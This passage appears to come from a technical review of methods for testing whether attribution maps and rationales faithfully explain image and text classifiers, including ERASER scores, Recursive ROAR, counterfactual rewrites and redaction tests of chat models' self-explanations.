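Designing the data does not guarantee that a network will use the intended features. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A correct attribution map would have left out the centre, and so would have scored worse when compared with the intended features.

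They therefore set a network's weights by hand. The network takes images of coloured patches on a nearly black background and reports which colour covers the most pixels. Its first layers detect exact colours and later layers count them, so every coloured pixel counts equally for or against the answer. One version ignores any colour it wasn't built to detect. In the other, those colours affect the count through random connections, to imitate a trained network's erratic behaviour on off-distribution inputs. Even pure black affects the count in this version, although it looks almost the same as the background.

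Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well they found the truly relevant pixels, then compared this ranking with the rankings from three metrics. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether their total attribution matches the change in the model's output.

| Network's response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
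| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

All three metrics agreed less with the ground truth when the network behaved erratically. The exact figures are uncertain, because recalculating the first row from the paper's rankings of eight methods gives different values (−0.36, −0.19 and 0.02). With either set of figures, insertion failed to identify the better methods. In a simpler task whose true background was black, the correlations were 0.94 or higher, which suggests that the metrics can work when the fill is right. A hand-built network is very different from a trained one, so passing this check is weaker evidence about a metric than failing it.

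In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) still used trained networks but made the images controllable. They rendered 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can leave out any of these parts when it draws a bird, so nothing has to be filled in where the part would be. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so a bird with only a beak and tail is not off-distribution. For these birds, every species that has the remaining parts counts as a correct answer.

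The *preservation check* closely resembles a recursive prediction test. It removes every part that the explanation doesn't mark and counts how often the predicted species stays the same. Because the designers know every species' parts, they also know which sets of parts identify a species. If three species share a beak and tail, a well-trained network that sees only those parts should divide its confidence among the three species, so a map that marks only the beak and tail should often fail the check.

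A map that marks all five parts passes automatically. Hesse and colleagues therefore measure how many unimportant parts and background objects a map leaves unmarked. They count a part or object as unimportant if removing it lowers the class's logit by less than 5%. This works less well when evidence is redundant. If either the beak or the tail would be enough, removing one at a time may change little, so both could count as unimportant.

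Across 24 combinations of network and explanation method, the order of the methods changed from one network to another. Most methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them.

### When metrics disagree

Nielsen and colleagues found that insertion and deletion tests can conflict, as Grad-CAM's results show. Among six attribution methods, Grad-CAM ranked first on insertion for all three networks, but last on deletion for two and second to last for the other. On the standard network, it was the only method that beat a map of random noise on insertion and the only one that did worse than noise on deletion. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that replaced pixels distort both tests. The random-noise control may also be partly responsible, because its pixels are scattered while Grad-CAM's maps are often smoother. A control map shaped like Grad-CAM's would help separate the two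 explanations.

Even perfect measurements can disagree. In a made-up example, a model is 90% confident that a photograph shows a cat. One attribution map marks the head, and another marks a strip across the head and body.

| Map | Confidence with only this region | Confidence without this region |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Strip | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The head is better for sufficiency, because keeping it alone lowers confidence by only 0.05. The strip is better for *comprehensiveness*, the fall in confidence when the marked region is removed, because removing it lowers confidence by 0.50. Both results are correct, and averaging them would hide the reason for the difference.

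Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and *infidelity* can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the squared error in predicting how much the output will change from the attribution scores. They trace such conflicts to three choices: which inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. An evaluator has to justify these choices by what the explanation is meant to show.

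Researchers have questioned the metrics themselves since at least 2019, when *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues) found that the same metrics were calculated in different ways and that the results could be statistically unreliable. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) checks reliability by ranking the attribution methods separately on each image and comparing the rankings. If the rankings differ widely, their average means little. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric, since one that merely rewarded bright maps could give the same ranking on every image.

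Recent studies differ on how well faithfulness metrics agree. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that rankings by ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually don't agree. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, found more agreement when they applied 13 attribution methods to models that read documents. Sufficiency correlated strongly with several other faithfulness metrics, but infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none. One possible reason for the infidelity result is that infidelity depends on the size of the scores, so doubling every score changes it without changing the ranking of the features.

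Infidelity did better in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which turns explanations into predictors and tests them on new data. Rankings of four methods by this test had an average correlation of 0.433 with infidelity and 0.452 with another established metric. The paper calculated the correlations within each combination of dataset, model and data split, because that is the setting in which someone has to choose a method. Pooling different models can be misleading, because two metrics may rank models similarly by how easy they are to explain but rank the methods differently.

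The taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises using several different metrics and reporting where they conflict. This is good advice if the metrics test the same claim. A poor deletion score, for example, doesn't refute the claim that a region is sufficient.

### What to report

A report on a recursive prediction test should give the following, in this order:

1. **Definition.** State whether the claim covers every completion, most completions from a named distribution, or a single fill.
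2. **Mask.** Give the rescaling, the treatment of negative scores and the threshold, and explain how the tester chose the threshold.
3. **Area.** Report the average share of the image kept and how much it varies, with results for several shares.
4. **Fill.** Use at least two fills of different kinds, and report what the model predicts for each fill alone.
5. **Agreement per class.** Give counts and intervals for each originally predicted class, separating right predictions from wrong ones. Add the changes in confidence or margin.
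6. **Recomputed map.** Report how similar the new map is to the original, and name the class that each one explains.
7. **Replaced context.** Keep the marked region, put it in other backgrounds, and report changes in both the prediction and the map.
8. **Random control.** Say what the random masks match and how many there were. Give the difference from the explanation as well as the p-value, and include a centred blob and maps from other images.
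9. **Spread over training runs.** Train the same network several times from different random starting points and repeat the test on each. Two networks with equal accuracy may rely on different features, so a difference between attribution methods that is smaller than this spread may not hold for the next network. If the claim concerns one deployed model, extra runs aren't necessary, but the result then applies only to that model.

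## Running the test on text and language models

In text, the features are words, or the word fragments called tokens that language models read. The attribution map becomes a set of highlighted words, often called a *rationale*, and the filtered input is the text with only those words kept. A tester can dim a pixel but can only keep or remove a word, so graded scores have to be converted into a yes-or-no choice for each word.

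### ERASER's two scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave the text version of the test its usual form in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Let *x* be the full text, *r* the rationale and *m* the model's probability for the class it predicted from the full text. Then

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*).

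A low "sufficiency" score is good, despite the confusing name, because it means the model's confidence drops little when it is given only the rationale. Comprehensiveness tests whether the rationale is necessary, and a high score is good. For methods that give graded scores, DeYoung and colleagues keep (or remove) the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They also score random rankings for comparison.

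Comparing against random rankings is important because attention weights beat them on only one of these three datasets. On film reviews, ranking words by the model's attention weights gave a sufficiency score of 0.097, far better than the 0.330 for random words. On FEVER, where the model checks claims against a source text, both scored 0.122. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, attention did worse than chance, scoring 0.583 against 0.487 for random words. The e-SNLI texts average only 16 tokens, so 20% of a text is about three tokens, which may explain why every method scored poorly there.

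Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) describe a model for detecting personal attacks in comments in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. The model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale looked almost perfectly sufficient for the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", just as a blank map does for an image without a triangle.

Their remedy is to compare each score with the *null difference*, the fall in confidence when the model gets no text at all. They also reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better. Leaving aside some clipping that keeps the scores between 0 and 1,

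normalised sufficiency = 1 − (*m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)) / (*m*(*x*) − *m*(empty))

normalised comprehensiveness = (*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)) / (*m*(*x*) − *m*(empty)).

In an invented example, the model's probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.80 for the rationale alone, 0.70 for the text without the rationale and 0.50 for an empty text. ERASER's sufficiency is then 0.10 and its comprehensiveness is 0.20. The normalised scores are 0.75 for sufficiency and 0.50 for comprehensiveness.

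Normalised sufficiency is the same as "retention" in ICE, the benchmark with random controls. With normalisation, an empty rationale correctly scores zero, but the score becomes unstable when the model is nearly as confident without any text as with the full text. For the harmless comment, removing all the text lowered confidence by only 0.029, so a change of 0.01 in the model's output would move the normalised score by about a third.

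Carton and colleagues applied these scores to rationales that people had marked, and many scored poorly. In one pair of sentences, annotators had marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction. Given only those words, the model lost nearly all its confidence, which the researchers attribute to its failure to learn the rule. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had stabilized, so the same rationale can score differently on two equally accurate versions of a model.

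ERASER's scores are also easy to game. Hsia and colleagues tried their wrapper, which detects whether a text is complete, on ERASER's dataset of clinical-trial reports. They added the two scores, reversing sufficiency so that higher is better. The wrapper raised the combined score of random highlights from −0.16 to 0.50, while LIME's highlights scored 0.01 without it. The wrapper did not change the model's performance on full texts.

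### Text that the model never saw

Suppose a reviewer writes "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", and the rationale is "superb". Deleting the rest leaves a one-word review. Deletion changes the length, the grammar and the position of the remaining words, and it can join words that were not adjacent. Replacing each word with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word, preserves the length and the positions. But a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may not have been trained to handle even one mask token, and this example would need seven in a row.

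Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that masking words can make importance scores partly arbitrary, although readers take the scores to describe what the model learned. For example, if a classifier is trained on single words, each labelled positive or negative, masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask token that never occurred in training. The model's output for that token comes largely from its starting weights and training settings, not from anything it learned about sentiment, and every importance score depends partly on that output. A more common objection is that nobody can tell whether performance fell because information was missing or because the text was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal reply that for one trained model there are no separate effects to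 distinguish, since the words changed and the output changed with them.

Hase and colleagues tested which way of removing words disturbs a model least. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy, using ten training runs for each condition. Replacing the words with mask tokens worked well, and so did blocking the network's attention to them. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model and averaging the predictions was often more than ten points less accurate than the best option, which is surprising because these fills look the most natural. Accuracy may be an imperfect measure of how strange the altered text is to the model, because a plausible new word can also add evidence for the wrong class.

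Their main remedy is to train the model on the kind of input the test uses. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly erased the differences between the ways of removing words.

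The training also changed the test results. The table gives ERASER's sufficiency, in percentage points, for BERT (a widely used text network) on SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs. Lower is better, and a negative score means confidence rose.

| How the method chooses words | Ordinary training | Training with masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |
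| Best of many random sets | −1.5 | 15.4 |

Anchors beat LIME on the ordinary models and lost to it on the others. The search in the last row tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best sufficiency score, so it is not a random control. On ordinary models, it usually found a few words that made the model at least as confident as the whole text did. Hase and colleagues think such words are easier to find when the input is strange, because strange input can more easily push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. The two columns describe different models, which may rely on different words, so the right-hand column doesn't simply correct the left-hand one.

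### What "recursive" means in Recursive ROAR

In a recursive prediction test, one trained model runs again on the input that its own explanation has filtered. *Recursive ROAR*, which Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, uses the word for something else. It adapts ROAR, the remove-and-retrain benchmark for images, in four steps:

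1. Train a model and calculate how important each token is.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in every text.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Recalculate importance with the new model, mask another 10%, and repeat until every token is gone.

"Recursive" here means recomputing importance and retraining after each round of masking. The procedure removes the important words instead of keeping them, so it doesn't test sufficiency.

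Recomputing importance with the retrained model deals with redundant evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", either "great" or "liked" is enough to identify the sentiment. If a model relies on "great", a faithful ranking may put "liked" near the bottom. Ordinary ROAR would then mask "great", the retrained model would rely on "liked" instead, and the faithful ranking would look bad. After the recomputation, "liked" should move to the top, and the next round masks it.

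The score compares two curves that plot performance against the share of tokens masked, one for the attribution method and one for random masking. It divides the area between them by the area between the random curve and the performance with all tokens masked. A score of 0% means the method did no better than random masking, and 100% means performance dropped immediately to the fully masked level.

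Madsen and colleagues tested four attribution methods on eight datasets and found that none was consistently best. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) and −13.9% for an older type of network. A known error can make an attribution method look worse than it is. If the tester masks "bad" only in negative reviews, the retrained model can learn that any "bad" still visible belongs to a positive review. Like ROAR, the test evaluates retrained models instead of the deployed one.

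Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) therefore dropped the retraining in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tune RoBERTa, an existing language model, once on the task. In each batch, they leave half of the texts intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. Across 16 datasets, this didn't lower performance on complete texts overall, though it sometimes took about twice as much training. They then run the repeated masking on this one model and recompute importance in every round.

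They also checked whether the masked texts were still familiar to the model, using a statistical test that compared the network's internal values on those texts with its values on randomly masked ones. The texts nearly always passed after masked fine-tuning but often failed after ordinary fine-tuning. They acknowledge that passing can't prove an input is familiar, but few other studies check for familiarity at all.

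On short film reviews, the plain gradient scored 40.4%. Masking one word at a time and recording the loss of confidence scored 171.3%. Scores can exceed 100% because this method separates words that support the label from words that oppose it. Masking only the supporting words leaves the opposing ones, and performance falls below what the model achieves with no words. The masking method leads partly because the test also works by masking words.

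The model was trained on texts with anywhere from none to all of their words missing, so it would also suit a test that keeps only the rationale. That test would require a new familiarity check, because an attribution method doesn't choose words at random.

### Replacing words with other fluent words

Masked fine-tuning suits networks such as BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained with mask tokens. Most current language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, in ordinary text that has no gaps. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) fill the gaps with fluent text instead of mask tokens.

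The test uses a second language model, trained to fill gaps in a sentence to suit a target label. It first masks the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, and the second model fills them in to suit the label that the original model ranked second. If the original model's prediction doesn't change, the test masks another 10%, up to half the text. A better attribution method should need fewer replacements.

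The original models were two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for the task and one trained to follow instructions in general. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh called an altered text off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. The table gives the share of altered short film reviews that were off-distribution, as a range over three attribution methods. The range in the first row also covers three editors.

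| What happens to the marked words | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| An editor rewrites them | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| A mask token replaces each one | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| The network can't attend to them | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

For the instruction-following model, the editors are clearly the better choice. The fine-tuned column is harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take it to mean that the fine-tuned model tolerates damaged text. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language a model needs to recognise odd text, so the figures may be low partly because the detector is poor.

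With one of the editors, flipping the fine-tuned model's prediction took changes to 33.4% of the tokens on average when the best attribution method chose them, compared with 44.6% for random choices. For the instruction-following model, the figures were much closer, at 40.8% and 44.8%. Texts whose prediction never flipped count as 50%, which brings the averages closer together. On news topics, no method consistently beat random choice for the instruction-following model.

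Like Recursive ROAR, this procedure changes the important words and leaves the rest. A sufficiency version would keep the rationale and have the editor rewrite everything else to fit a different label. If the prediction stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence of sufficiency than an unchanged prediction after masking the other words, because the rewritten text would support the other label.

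### Asking a chat model which words mattered

A chat model can supply its own rationale. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) ask a model to classify a text and list the words anyone would need to determine the answer. They replace those words with a visible redaction mark and ask the same model to classify the redacted text in a new session, so that the earlier conversation can't influence the answer. The model may answer "unknown". The explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text.

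This tests necessity. The closest analogue of a recursive prediction test redacts everything else:

| What the tester redacts | A good explanation predicts | Property | ERASER's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words that the model named | The answer changes or becomes "unknown" | Necessity | Comprehensiveness |
| Every other word | The answer stays the same | Sufficiency | Sufficiency |

Madsen and colleagues ran only the necessity version. To test robustness to context as well, a tester could redact the other words, ask again in a fresh session which words mattered, and compare the two lists.

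On easy tasks, passing the sufficiency version would be weak evidence for an explanation. A model that names "superb" as its reason will almost certainly call that word alone positive, whether or not the word produced its original answer. In the necessity version, a page full of redaction marks may itself prompt the answer "unknown". Redacting the same number of random words would show how often that happens.

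The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest, because they come from Llama 2, Falcon and the first Mistral model. They varied by task and model. For the largest Llama 2, the words the model named were necessary in a word puzzle and a task on whether one passage follows from another, but not in film reviews. The much smaller Mistral did best on film reviews. Asking what "you" would answer instead of what "a human" would answer made little difference, as would be expected if the model was naming the words a person would name. Madsen and colleagues note that such a model could pass the test without any access to its own workings.

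### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) repeated the necessity test in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They used two older models, both versions of Tulu 2 built on Llama 2. When the models were asked to name the single most important word, redacting that word changed the prediction in only 12% to 25% of cases, depending on the model and task.

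Those figures look worse than they are, because redacting a single word often can't change the prediction, whichever word is chosen. Doi and colleagues also redacted each word in turn to find the one that lowered the model's confidence most. For the smaller model on short social-media posts, redacting that word changed the prediction only 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the word the model named. Most posts contain more than one clue, and with two possible labels, hardly any other choice of one word could do better than 34%. A necessity score for a chat model should therefore be compared with the highest achievable score as well as a random baseline.

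They then trained the models to name the most influential word. The score rose in five of the six combinations of model and task, for example from 12% to 30% for the smaller model on the posts. Training on the posts also helped the larger model a little on two other tasks. But the training examples were made with the same kind of redaction as the test, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well on this particular test.

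*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to edit a text so that their own answer would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits fell more often on the evidence that people had marked. Prompts that guided the model with a rationale produced smaller, more human-looking edits, but these were less likely to change the answer. An edit can therefore be more plausible but less faithful. A successful edit shows that the new wording was enough to change the answer, but it doesn't establish whether the original words were enough to produce the original answer.

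Researchers disagree about whether such tests suit current models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests rest on assumptions that don't hold for self-explanations. It also gives reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful, including that asking a model to explain its prediction may change how it makes that prediction. A tester can reduce this problem by recording the answer before asking for the explanation.

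*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that existing metrics don't scale to the most capable models, and instead measures how much a model's explanations help an observer predict its behaviour. The explanations did help, and they contained information that the observer could not have worked out from the model's inputs and outputs alone, though some were badly misleading. These results for current models are more encouraging than the redaction results for older ones, but the two tests measure different properties. An explanation can help an observer predict a model's next answer even if the words it cites would not be enough to reproduce its previous one.
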